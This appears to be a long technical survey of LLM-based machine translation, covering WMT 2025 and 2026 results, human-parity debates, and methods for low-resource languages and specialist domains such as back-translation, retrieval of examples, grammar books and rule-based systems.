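Each source was a whole document, or the opening of a long one. The organisers gave every LLM the same plain instruction to translate it in full, and if a model lost the paragraph breaks, they had it translate one paragraph at a time. The uniform set-up still favoured some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering, while Qwen3-235B ran with its reasoning mode switched off. Translation-tuned models that the organisers added, such as TowerPlus, did not receive the instructions used in their training.

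### The 2025 results

The table gives the human ratings. They are ESA scores, except for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, which have MQM scores, where 0 is perfect.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine | Winning cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | Human |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.9 | Gemini |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | Algharb, 88.4 | Algharb |
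| English–Czech | 84.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 | Gemini |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | Human |
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | Human |
| English–Italian | none | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.4 | Gemini, GemTrans, GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | Human |
| English–Korean | −1.9 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, −2.5 | Human, Shy-hunyuan-MT, Gemini |
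| English–Maasai | 9.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.8 | Gemini |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | Gemini |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.2 | Gemini |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.3 | Gemini, Algharb, Wenyiil |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.7 | Gemini |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92.9 | Gemini, GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT |
| Japanese–Chinese | −3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −4.4 | Human |

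Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine translation system, or statistically tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs. When human translations are included in the ranking, Gemini was best or tied for best in 10 pairs, compared with 6 for the human translations.

The organisers form clusters from significance tests. They compare each pair of systems using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a threshold of 5%, which ranks the differences in segment scores by size and tests whether those in one system's favour outweigh the others. Each system gets a range of possible ranks, which extends up and down the list until it reaches a system that is significantly better or worse. A new cluster begins wherever the ranges on either side do not overlap.

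In Czech–Ukrainian, Gemini scored 92.9, GPT-4.1 scored 92.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 91.8. Gemini was significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the test found no significant difference between GPT-4.1 and either of them. Their rank ranges were 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, and because these overlap, all three systems were placed in the winning cluster. A shared cluster means only that the data could not split the systems into separate groups, so it does not show that they are equally good.

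The tests can also find differences that aren't there. A language pair with 19 entries has 171 possible comparisons. If all the entries were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce eight or nine significant differences by chance, on average.

### Has machine translation reached human quality?

Claims of human parity are older than LLMs. In 2018 Microsoft announced that a dedicated model had matched professional translators on Chinese–English news. Other researchers objected that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, which made them easier to translate, and that raters had seen sentences without their context. The 2025 evaluation avoids both problems because its source texts were originally written in the source language and its annotators saw whole documents.

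Even so, the Russian result does not establish that machines translate better than people. Each human entry was one agency's translation, and different sponsors hired different agencies. Human translations of the same English texts scored 70.5 in Russian and 89.2 in Japanese. Different annotators explain part of that gap, but two LLM judges also gave the Russian human translation the lowest average of the 13 they scored. Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT's human translations do not undergo the editing that a sworn or published translation would. In 2023, the organisers found that their Chinese–English human translation was worse than most of the machine output.

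The Maasai result is a clearer warning. Gemini's lead over a professional translator was statistically significant, but they scored only 9.8 and 9.6 out of 100. Either the translation or the ratings must have gone badly wrong, so the result can't be used to judge parity.

Some of the results in which machines outperformed human translators are harder to dismiss. For Czech speech, the human translators worked from automatic transcripts that people had corrected, an advantage the competing systems did not have, but the human translations still lost overall in both Czech pairs. The researcher who re-annotated 40 Serbian documents also found fewer errors in Gemini's translations than in the human ones. Of 15 error-free translated segments, Gemini produced seven, Shy-hunyuan-MT five and the human translators three.

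By 2025 the best LLM could beat an ordinary commissioned translation in several well-resourced language pairs, at least when translations were scored by counting errors, with no credit for style. It had not done so in Icelandic, where the human translation led by 10 points, or in Estonian or Japanese.

### Which texts were hardest

Speech was the hardest text type. The figures below are averages of the best scores in the 11 language pairs from English other than English-Maasai.

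| Text type | Average of the best scores |
|---|---|
| Speech | 82.8 |
| News | 87.5 |
| Social media | 89.0 |
| Fiction | 94.5 |

Speech received the lowest score in eight of the 11 pairs. Systems could use the original video, but the transcripts came from a speech recogniser and contained its mistakes. A wrong word in the transcript carries over into the translation unless the system detects that it makes no sense. At WMT26, the company Dubformer presented a system that translates "the Video, Not the Transcript", according to the title in the programme on Machine Translate.

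The high score for fiction is weak evidence that LLMs are good at literature. The English fiction was a single amateur story from a fan-fiction archive, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty. For news, they chose opinion pieces because these are more complex in style than ordinary reporting.

### Will LLMs replace dedicated models?

Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Paradigm Shift* that the future of machine translation lies with LLMs. They point to abilities that earlier systems lacked or had only in part, such as translating long documents, writing in a requested style and revising a translation in dialogue with the user. Ataman and colleagues consider LLMs and dedicated models complementary, which would mean that dedicated models remain useful wherever LLMs are weak or too expensive.

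For well-resourced languages, the rankings support Lyu and colleagues. Every machine translation system in a winning cluster in 2025 was an LLM. But nobody entered a dedicated model of comparable size and age. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and dates from 2022, and the encoder-decoders that teams trained from scratch had fewer than a billion. The rankings therefore show that the available LLMs beat the available dedicated models, but not which design would win with the same data and computing power.

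The commercial services also make the comparison harder because their designs are secret. One of them, listed as ONLINE-B, shared third place in Serbian with 90.6 points, ahead of the human translation, but it may or may not be a dedicated model.

Ataman and colleagues' argument for dedicated models has better support in languages with little data. In Bhojpuri, which is spoken in India and Nepal, NLLB scored 75.6 and was statistically tied with DeepSeek-V3, an LLM about 200 times its size. In Icelandic, however, NLLB scored 24.1 against Gemini's 77.6, so a shortage of data does not by itself make the older model competitive. Some researchers now combine the two kinds of model. A study of Ainu–Japanese translation in the WMT26 programme, for example, supplements a general LLM with a dedicated model and dictionaries. The programme also includes a rule-based system for Northern Sámi.

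I think the more useful comparison in 2025 was between general LLMs and LLMs tuned for translation. Algharb, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, won English–Chinese outright with 88.4 points. Qwen3-235B, a general model from the same family with about 17 times as many parameters, scored 84.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.8.

Comparing tuned models with their own base models is more direct. UvA-MT is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B, and annotators scored it higher than the base model in all five language pairs where they rated both. The gain was large in Italian (from 53.6 to 71.8) and Icelandic (from 16.5 to 30.6) but small in Serbian (from 74.8 to 76.2).

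Tuning a model for translation can also make it worse in some language pairs. Human raters scored Cohere's general model, Command A, and its translation version, CommandA-WMT, in eight language pairs. The translation version scored higher in six, including English–Czech, where the score rose from 76.4 to 82.6. In Egyptian Arabic the score fell from 74.0 to 34.6, most likely because CommandA-WMT often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. CommandA-WMT also used extra steps to search for and revise its output, so tuning may not fully explain the gains or the losses.

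Specialised translation models therefore still exist, but most are now LLMs themselves. This supports Lyu and colleagues' view of the underlying technology and is compatible with the division of labour that Ataman and colleagues expect.

### What changed in 2026

WMT (2026) dropped the automatic preselection for its October 2026 conference and announced that people would rate every submitted system except obviously broken ones. It also planned two changes to the human evaluation.

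The first change is contrastive rating, which *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes in its subtitle as "Human Evaluation of Multiple Translations at Once". A strict annotator who rates two translations of the same paragraph will score both lower, so the strictness largely cancels out when the scores are compared. If a different person rates each translation, a difference in strictness can look like a difference in quality.

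The second change is dynamic sampling, which adjusts how many ratings each system receives as the results come in. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 100 times as many ratings as detecting a gap of 10. A system that is far behind therefore needs only a few ratings, and annotators can spend more time on systems with similar scores. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) also addresses how to distribute ratings among systems.

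The 2026 WMT task will provide less evidence about human parity. WMT encouraged translators to post-edit machine output when they prepared the references, and a post-edited reference is not an independent human translation. It also planned to leave many language pairs without any reference. The organisers planned to include fewer proprietary LLMs, so a commercial model's absence from most of the 2026 rankings would not mean that it had lost.

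Only the programme entry for the findings paper, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", is available here, and it contains no rankings. Competing teams had to write their papers before the human evaluation results were ready. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026), for instance, uses an LLM judge to compare a 14-billion-parameter translation model with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), by the Tencent Hunyuan Team, offers a wider comparison on 20 of the 2026 language pairs, again without human ratings. The table shows scores from two automatic evaluations. TransRubric, Tencent's own, averages judgments from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. GEMBA uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

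| System | Type | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General LLM, reasoning | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General LLM, reasoning | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General LLM, reasoning | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General LLM, reasoning | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General LLM, reasoning | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Translation-tuned LLM | 85.6 | 81.1 |
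| Index-Translate-35B-A3B | Translation-tuned LLM | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Microsoft Translator | Commercial service | 66.5 | 67.0 |

The ranking of the top models is not very reliable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads on TransRubric, where it is one of the two judges scoring its own translations. GPT-6.1-Sol is almost 8 points ahead of Index-Translate on TransRubric but only 0.2 ahead on GEMBA, so whether general LLMs have any real lead over translation-tuned ones depends on the evaluation. Automatic metrics also overrated Tencent's 2025 model, Shy-hunyuan-MT.

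In both evaluations, though, Microsoft Translator is far behind, by at least 12 points. The gap is much smaller on FLORES-200, an older benchmark of general sentences. For pairs that combine English with a language other than Chinese, Microsoft Translator scores 89.1 on TransRubric there, against 95.2 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Harder texts probably explain part of the wider gap on the 2026 test. The rest may come from the added instructions, such as a required level of formality, which count as part of the task but which a conventional translation service may have no way to receive.

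### Making the choice

For a common language pair, a current general LLM should be the first candidate, preferably with reasoning on if the cost and delay are acceptable. In Tencent's comparison, reasoning raised Qwen3.8-Max from 86.9 to 91.3 on TransRubric and from 81.3 to 83.5 on GEMBA.

A translation-tuned open model is the natural alternative for an organisation that must keep texts on its own computers or translate very large volumes. It should support the languages needed, because tuning for some languages can leave a model weaker in others. A dedicated model is also worth testing if the language has little data, the hardware is modest, or the organisation already has one that works well.

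An overall ranking is only useful for drawing up this shortlist. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall in 2025 by a wide margin, but it scored 60.6 points in Egyptian Arabic, while GPT-4.1 scored 77.0.

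## Training data and languages with little of it

Every translation system that learns from text does worse in languages with little text, but LLMs need a different kind of text from earlier systems. Phrase-based systems and dedicated neural models needed parallel data. An LLM can manage with very little parallel data if its training text contained plenty of both languages. That training text contains too little of most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

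### The learning curves of 2017

Koehn and Knowles trained English–Spanish systems on WMT data containing 385.7 million English words, then on half of that, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024. The table gives the BLEU scores at three points on the resulting curves.

| Share of the data | English words | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1024 | 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 1/16 | 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
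| All | 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

At 25 words per sentence, these amounts come to about 15,000, 1 million and 15 million sentence pairs.

The training data doubled ten times between the smallest set and the largest. The phrase-based system gained 12 points, or 1.2 per doubling, which fits an older observation that each doubling adds a roughly fixed amount to a phrase-based system's score. The neural system gained 4 points per doubling up to 1/16 of the full data and about 1.35 per doubling after that.

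A neural network trained on too little data produces fluent text that has nothing to do with the source, whereas a phrase table with few entries can still translate the phrases it contains. In Koehn and Knowles's experiment, the network trained on the smallest dataset translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With 1/64 of the full data, the network translated "Republican" as "Syrian", and with 1/32 it translated the whole phrase correctly. They mostly used their toolkit's default settings, so a network adapted to small datasets could probably have done better with this little data.

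The phrase-based system could also use untranslated text. When Koehn and Knowles gave it a language model trained on 2 billion words, its score on the full data rose from 28.4 to 30.4, close to the neural system's 31.1. An encoder-decoder has no separate language model to improve, so researchers had to turn untranslated text into sentence pairs to train on it.

### Back-translation

The standard method for languages with little training data is back-translation, introduced for neural models in 2016. Suppose a developer wants to translate from English into Ligurian, a Romance language of north-western Italy, and has a few sentence pairs and a larger collection of Ligurian texts. The developer first trains a model to translate from Ligurian to English and uses it to translate the Ligurian texts. The developer then pairs each English translation with its Ligurian source sentence and trains the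 English–Ligurian model on these pairs and the original ones.

Translating from Ligurian into English puts the machine's mistakes in the English input, while the Ligurian that the new model learns to produce was written by people. The developer can repeat the process, since a better English–Ligurian model can create better training data for the Ligurian–English model. But the first Ligurian–English model has to be reasonably good. If it is as poor as the 2017 network trained on 1/1024 of the data, the English sentences will have little to do with the Ligurian ones, and training on them teaches the new model to ignore its input.

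An LLM can replace the first reverse model in back-translation. LLMs tend to translate better out of a small language than into it, and back-translation needs only the easier direction. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026) examines this asymmetry for six varieties of Romansh, a Romance language of Switzerland. Back-translation is also useful for large languages when the target text has a property worth preserving. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cohere collected social media posts in eight languages, labelled them as formal or informal, and translated them into English, so that the training targets kept the formality of real posts.

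### Sharing one model among many languages

Developers can also train one model on many languages. The languages share the network's parameters and, where their words look alike, its subword tokens. A model that has learned Italian already has much of the grammar and vocabulary it needs for Ligurian. This reuse is called transfer, and it works best between related languages.

Languages in a multilingual model also compete for the same parameters. Arivazhagan and colleagues (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, trained a single dedicated translation model on 103 languages. Compared with using separate models for each language pair, sharing one model improved translation for low-resource languages but worsened it for high-resource languages. A larger network reduced this loss in quality.

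How much each side gains depends partly on how often each language appears in training. In temperature sampling, a language with $n_i$ sentence pairs supplies the share

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}}$$

of the training examples. At $T=1$, languages appear in proportion to their data. Raising the temperature $T$ moves the shares towards equality. The table shows the effect for German with 1 million pairs and Ligurian with 10,000, over a training run of 1.01 million examples.

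| Temperature | German share | Ligurian share | Uses of each German pair | Uses of each Ligurian pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 71.5% | 28.5% | 0.72 | 28.8 |
| No limit | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.51 | 50.5 |

At $T=5$, which was a common choice, more than a quarter of the training examples are in Ligurian, but they are the same 10,000 sentences repeated almost 29 times, and the model may start to memorise them. More than a quarter of the German data also goes unused. Changing $T$ therefore shifts the effects of the shortage between languages, but it can't add new Ligurian data.

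### When more parallel data made Llama 2 worse

Dedicated translation models had nearly always improved with more parallel data. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for German–English translation and found that too much data made it worse. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 2 BLEU points with the first 10,000 sentence pairs and peaked at 100,000, with a BLEU score of 41.6 and a COMET score of 83.9. It did worse with 5 or 10 million pairs. The 13-billion-parameter model was best with 10,000 pairs, and its BLEU score fell from 43.6 to 42.5 with 100,000 pairs and 40.0 with 10 million.

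These peaks are approximate because they come from one language pair and one test set, and the researchers tried the larger model at only those three sizes. But the decline is too large to dismiss, and it appears in both models.

Pang and colleagues suggest that LLMs acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and that too much parallel data may disrupt it. On this view, the first few thousand pairs mainly show the model which task to perform, and the rest repeat what it already knew or, in some cases, replace it with something worse. The quality of the pairs may also be a cause. They were sampled at random from WMT's pool of 300 million, many of them gathered from the web. A model that already wrote better English than the average pair would get worse by imitating the average. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it has no comparison with carefully chosen pairs.

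The training schedule may also have contributed. Pang and colleagues saved the model every 500 steps and reported the best score. Each step used 48 examples, so the first saved version from the run on 10 million pairs had been trained on only 24,000. Some versions from that run had therefore been trained on no more data than the smaller runs used, yet even the best scored lower. One possible reason is that developers usually reduce the learning rate during a run, so the early part of a very long run makes larger, rougher changes to the model.

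Later practice fits the explanation based on quality. Cohere trained its 2026 translation model in five stages and used human parallel data only in the first. After that stage, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without major errors, so a random sample would have taught it little. The company kept only documents that an early model translated badly, or for which the human translation was better than the model's. It generated new translations of these with other models and discarded any that an LLM judge scored below 70 out of 100. Over the remaining four stages, the model's average score from an LLM judge on WMT25 texts rose from 71.3 to 81.8. But the stages also changed the training method, so better data may account for only part of the gain.

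### Translations that LLMs meet by accident

Developers of general LLMs don't usually set out to collect parallel data, but the web contains a lot of it. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou et al., 2023) reports more than 30 million translation pairs, covering at least 44 languages, in the training text of PaLM, an LLM that Google introduced in 2022. That is more sentence pairs than Koehn and Knowles had for English and Spanish, although PaLM's were spread over many languages.

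They also trained small models with and without the bilingual text. Removing it made translation substantially worse, though less so in larger models. This supports Balashov's idea that LLMs learn "locally", from translations that appear near their originals, but the smaller effect in larger models means that they may also learn "globally".

However, the translations that appear in training data by accident don't help much with languages that have little text. In PaLM's training text, languages with less monolingual text also had fewer translation pairs.

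### How uneven pretraining affects translation

English made up 89.70% of Llama 2's training data and German 0.17%, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. Meta trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, so the German share is still roughly 3.4 billion tokens. The Hebrew share, under 0.005%, is fewer than 100 million.

The table gives results for translation out of English, with BLEU first and COMET second. The fine-tuned column shows the best score that Pang and colleagues reached with parallel data for each language. ALMA and TowerInstruct are versions of Llama 2 that other developers had adapted to several languages, but not Hebrew.

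| Target language | Share of Llama 2's data | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | ALMA-7B | TowerInstruct-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.17% | 28.3 / 84.5 | 30.2 / 85.3 | 29.8 / 85.7 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 22.5 / 78.4 | 29.5 / 83.0 | 31.4 / 83.5 |
| Ukrainian | 0.07% | 25.2 / 88.8 | 10.6 / 88.3 | 12.4 / 87.0 |
| Hebrew | under 0.005% | 19.8 / 78.6 | 0.7 / 57.4 | 2.5 / 44 |

Comparing scores along a row is more informative than comparing them down a column, because neither metric is comparable across languages. In German and Chinese, the adapted models beat a model fine-tuned for that one language pair, but in Hebrew they were useless.

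On Ukrainian, the adapted models scored less than half as much as the fine-tuned one on BLEU, but almost the same on COMET. Pang and colleagues credit the high COMET scores to the models' training on Russian, a related language. They may be right, but the models could also have got these scores by writing partly in Russian, which would share few exact words with a Ukrainian reference while meaning much the same. Reading a few dozen outputs would show whether they did.

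Translation into German and Chinese improved sharply with the first 10,000 parallel sentence pairs, and translation into Ukrainian did so between 100,000 and 500,000. Hebrew had no such jump but kept improving as the data grew. A few thousand pairs were enough to bring out the German that Llama 2 had already learned, whereas it had to learn most of its Hebrew from the parallel data. For Hebrew, then, this 2023 LLM depended on parallel data much as a dedicated translation model did in 2017. Translation into English was steadier for every language except Hebrew, since the model already wrote English well.

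Newer models are trained on far more text in many languages, and a leading LLM of 2026 is unlikely to have trouble with Hebrew. The problem now lies with smaller languages. Signoroni and Rychly (2026) tested several small LLMs on translation between Italian and six varieties from Italy, including Friulian, Ligurian and Sardinian. The models did badly in both directions, and further pretraining and fine-tuning one of them worked no better than simply prompting it to translate. Cohere's 2026 model supports 50 languages, including Maltese and Icelandic but not Ligurian.

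New training methods can widen the gap between high- and low-resource languages. Synthetic data for a language is only as good as the model that generates it, and an LLM judge can reward good translations only in languages it handles well. When Cohere trained its model by reinforcement learning with an LLM judge, some scores improved, but quality fell in a few low-resource languages where the judge was weak. The company had to add another stage of training to fix this. Automatic metrics are also less reliable in low-resource languages, which makes such declines harder to notice, and models hallucinate more in them.

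### Can an LLM learn a language from a grammar book?

Linguists have written grammars of many languages that have almost no other published text. If an LLM could learn from a grammar as a student does, a single book might replace millions of sentence pairs.

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2024) tested whether LLMs could learn to translate Kalamang from reference materials. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and practically no presence on the web. The LLMs received material from a grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Their best chrF scores were 44.7 for translation into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

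*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2025) tested which parts of a grammar book help an LLM translate. A grammar book contains explanations ("the object comes before the verb") and example sentences with translations. When the researchers separated the two, they found that the example sentences accounted for almost all of the improvement in translation. A dedicated translation model fine-tuned on the same small set of parallel sentences performed about as well as an LLM given the whole book. The explanations did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

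The LLMs learned to translate some Kalamang from the prompt, which a dedicated model cannot do without changing its weights. But the reply shows that they learned it mostly from parallel data, as they usually learn from in-context examples, and there is little sign that they could apply a stated grammar rule. Anyone with a limited budget should therefore gain more from a day spent translating more sentences than from a day spent scanning a grammar.

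Both studies used models that are now old, and models that reason before answering might make better use of rules. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) states that even frontier models cannot translate Kalamang unaided, but it cites the 2024 paper for this claim. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) still considers reference grammars an aid to translation, but concedes that LLMs may have only a limited understanding of them.

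Researchers are now trying to train models directly to translate unseen languages using reference material in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes a prompt for Kalamang that contains the closest dictionary entries to words in the source, translated sentences with similar words, a passage from the grammar, and an instruction to reason step by step about the language before translating. As the title indicates, the researchers use reinforcement learning to improve how models use such material. If that works, it could reopen the question of how much a grammar helps translation.

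### Finding useful examples for each sentence

The dispute over Kalamang suggests putting parallel examples in the prompt, but a collection of 100,000 pairs may be too large or too expensive to include with every request. A retrieval system can select the most relevant pairs instead. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method at WMT26 to ten languages, one of them in two scripts, without fine-tuning. For each sentence, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received up to 80 retrieved pairs, up to 49 further examples, and a short description of the language.

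BM25, the retrieval formula, gives each stored sentence $s$ a score for the new sentence $q$:

$$\text{score}(q,s)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,s)\,(k+1)}{f(w,s)+k\left(1-b+b\,|s|/\bar{L}\right)}.$$

Here $f(w,s)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in $s$, $|s|$ is the length of $s$, and $\bar{L}$ is the average length. The factor $\text{idf}(w)$ is larger for rarer words. The constants $k$ and $b$, here 1.5 and 0.75, limit the credit for repeated words and for long sentences. For a headline like "India loses 0-8 in hockey", a stored sentence about hockey will score far higher than one that shares only the word "in". The search must compare sentences in the source language. An earlier version of the system always searched the Spanish side, so it would have failed when translating into Spanish.

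The table gives the results for the five languages with the least official data. The scores are chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words. The researchers took the development sentences from the training data, and WMT supplied the test sentences.

| Language | Stored pairs | From English, development | From English, test | Into English, development | Into English, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
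| Bodo | 114,410 | 72.1 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 62.1 |
| Nagamese | 10,169 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 64.7 | 44.7 |
| Tagin | 4,421 | 43.3 | 24.1 | 45.8 | 17.7 |
| Kokborok | 2,102 | 51.6 | 33.7 | 86.3 | 41.6 |
| Karbi | 899 | 44.8 | 33.9 | 60.8 | none |

The system had the best BLEU and chrF++ scores of all the entries for translation from English into Karbi and Nagamese, even though it had only 899 stored pairs for Karbi. Other entries did better in Bodo, where developers have enough data for fine-tuning.

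Most scores fell steeply between the development and test sets, and the score for Kokborok into English fell by more than half. The development sentences came from the same sources as the stored pairs, so the retriever could probably find near-copies of them. The researchers also chose the best of 16 settings using just 50 sentences, which favours settings that scored well by chance. A better test of a retrieval system would hold out whole documents from sources that the stored pairs do not include.

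The subject of the examples also mattered. The team had machine-translated about 29,000 image captions into three of the languages, because similar data had helped most in an earlier contest on image captions. They left the captions out at WMT26, where the texts were sports news and government proceedings. Captions share few words with such texts, so BM25 would rarely select them.

An explicit instruction can sometimes fix an error that more examples would not. When translating into Bodo, a Tibeto-Burman language that shares the Devanagari script with Hindi, Gemini occasionally produced something resembling Hindi. Stating in the prompt that the language was Bodo stopped this. Results for Manipuri were harder to explain. On the development data, translation from English scored 62.3 in Bengali script and 36.9 in Meitei Mayek, a script that is rare online. The researchers suspected that Gemini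 had seen less text in Meitei Mayek, but that doesn't explain why Meitei Mayek scored higher than Bengali script on the test data.

### Dictionaries and rules

Small languages often have a dictionary, which covers more words than a few thousand example sentences. The simplest method looks up each source word and adds its possible translations to the prompt. But many words have several meanings, and a dictionary doesn't show which one a sentence needs or how to inflect the translation. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* therefore adds a parser's grammatical analysis to the prompt. In *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues try using a larger related language together with a few sample translations.

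In 2026, WMT added three small European languages to its main task: Ligurian, Ladin (a Romance language of the Dolomites) and Northern Sámi (a Uralic language of northern Norway, Sweden and Finland). The entries in the programme on Machine Translate take very different approaches. One is titled "Learning the Limits of LLM Adaptation for Ligurian and Ladin", and another title describes an LLM framework "with Explicit Linguistic Knowledge".

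In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used only general LLMs for all 23 language pairs, including these three. The group had fine-tuned Gemma in 2025 but trained no models this time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced several drafts of each text, and Gemini selected one. The group had tested this selection step only for translation from English into Chinese and Russian, where LLM judges are strong. A judge that is weak in Ligurian may do no better than picking a draft at random.

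The rule-based entry for Northern Sámi used the open-source platform Apertium, whose systems resemble the transfer systems of the 1970s. Its developer created a new language pair "by crossing dictionaries and translating rules". Crossing dictionaries means linking two of them through a shared language, so that a Sámi–Norwegian and a Norwegian–English dictionary produce a Sámi–English one. The method needs no parallel text, but it multiplies ambiguities. The Norwegian noun *rett* can mean a dish or a court of law, so a Sámi word for a dish may be translated as "court" until someone deletes the dictionary entry.

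LLMs can also help hand-written translation rules handle more sentences. Rules for a small language cover only a limited set of sentence patterns, which ordinary English rarely fits. In LLM-assisted rule-based translation, an LLM first breaks the English into simple statements that fit the patterns, and the rules then build the sentences in the target language. In *Comparing LLM-Based Translation Approaches for Extremely Low-Resource Languages*, Coleman, Rosales and colleagues tested an improved version against four alternatives, including retrieval and fine-tuning, on 150 English sentences. The rule-based method did best, though the test was small. The approach loses detail that the rules can't express, but it can guarantee correct grammar in a language that the LLM has never learned.

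Some developers still build phrase-based systems. *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026) reports BLEU scores of 15.0 for translation from Pnar, a language of north-eastern India, into English and 10.1 for the other direction. The system left many English words untranslated in the sample Pnar output, and they make up much of the text, so its failures are easy to see.

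### With 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million sentence pairs

A language that a current LLM already writes fluently needs far less data than one it can barely imitate, so the model's ability is worth testing before deciding what to do with parallel data. One test is to have the model translate 100 unpublished sentences in each direction, without examples, and have a native speaker read the results.

A team with only a thousand sentence pairs has too few to train a translation model and does best to use them in prompts. It can keep about 200 for testing and use the rest as examples. Eight hundred short pairs might come to 80,000 tokens, which fits into the prompt of many current LLMs, so retrieving a selection of examples for each translation may be necessary only to save money. The prompt can also include dictionary entries for the words in the source text and a note on the script and language variety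 required. If the LLM still can't write the language, and someone can describe its grammar formally, a rule-based system is worth considering.

Collecting more translations is likely to help most. Openly licensed datasets for small languages are growing. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task of the Open Language Data Initiative* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the task accepted seven extensions of existing collections and one new training set. Official documents are another source. Brazil's constitution exists in Nheengatu, an indigenous language of the Amazon, and *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) presents an open translation system for the language and a reproducible method for building its corpus.

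Fine-tuning becomes a serious option with 100,000 sentence pairs. If the LLM already handles both languages well, a good approach is to start with the 10,000 cleanest pairs and add more only while results on a held-out test improve. Otherwise, it is better to use all the pairs, start from a model that covers a related language, and add back-translated text. A stronger LLM that retrieves examples from the same pairs is a useful comparison, because this simpler method may work better. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at following other instructions, so the comparison should include any requirements on terms or style.

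Ten million sentence pairs are enough to train a dedicated model from scratch, which makes sense where speed and cost matter more than the last few points of quality. Fine-tuning an LLM works better with most of those pairs left out. The first step is to remove duplicates, misaligned pairs and text in the wrong language. The LLM then translates a large sample of the remaining sources, and the pairs worth keeping are those where a reliable judge finds the human translation better than the model's. The discarded pairs can still serve as examples for retrieval.

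## Specialist domains, rare words and required terms

There are hundreds of millions of German-English sentence pairs, but few are about laboratory equipment, so a system that translates German news well can fail on a laboratory manual. Specialist texts contain words that are rare elsewhere, use common words in unusual senses, and follow conventions that readers in the field expect. Researchers use the term "domain" for a kind of text with its own vocabulary and style.

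### Trained on the Koran, tested on law

In *Salute the Classic*, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 separately on German–English sentence pairs from each of five domains (law, medicine, IT, the Koran and film subtitles), then tested each model on all five. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on law scored 62.0 BLEU on legal text, about 3 points more than an encoder-decoder trained on the same domain. The Llama model trained on the Koran scored 40 BLEU points and 14.4 COMET points lower on legal text than the Llama model trained on law.

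This is an extreme case. The Koran is a single book, so it probably supplied far fewer sentence pairs than the legal texts, and the drop may reflect the amount of data as well as the subject. Legal texts also repeat fixed formulas, and a model that has learned them can match a reference almost word for word. The result mainly shows how much narrow fine-tuning can reduce translation quality outside its own domain. An LLM without such tuning might do much better on law than the Koran model did.

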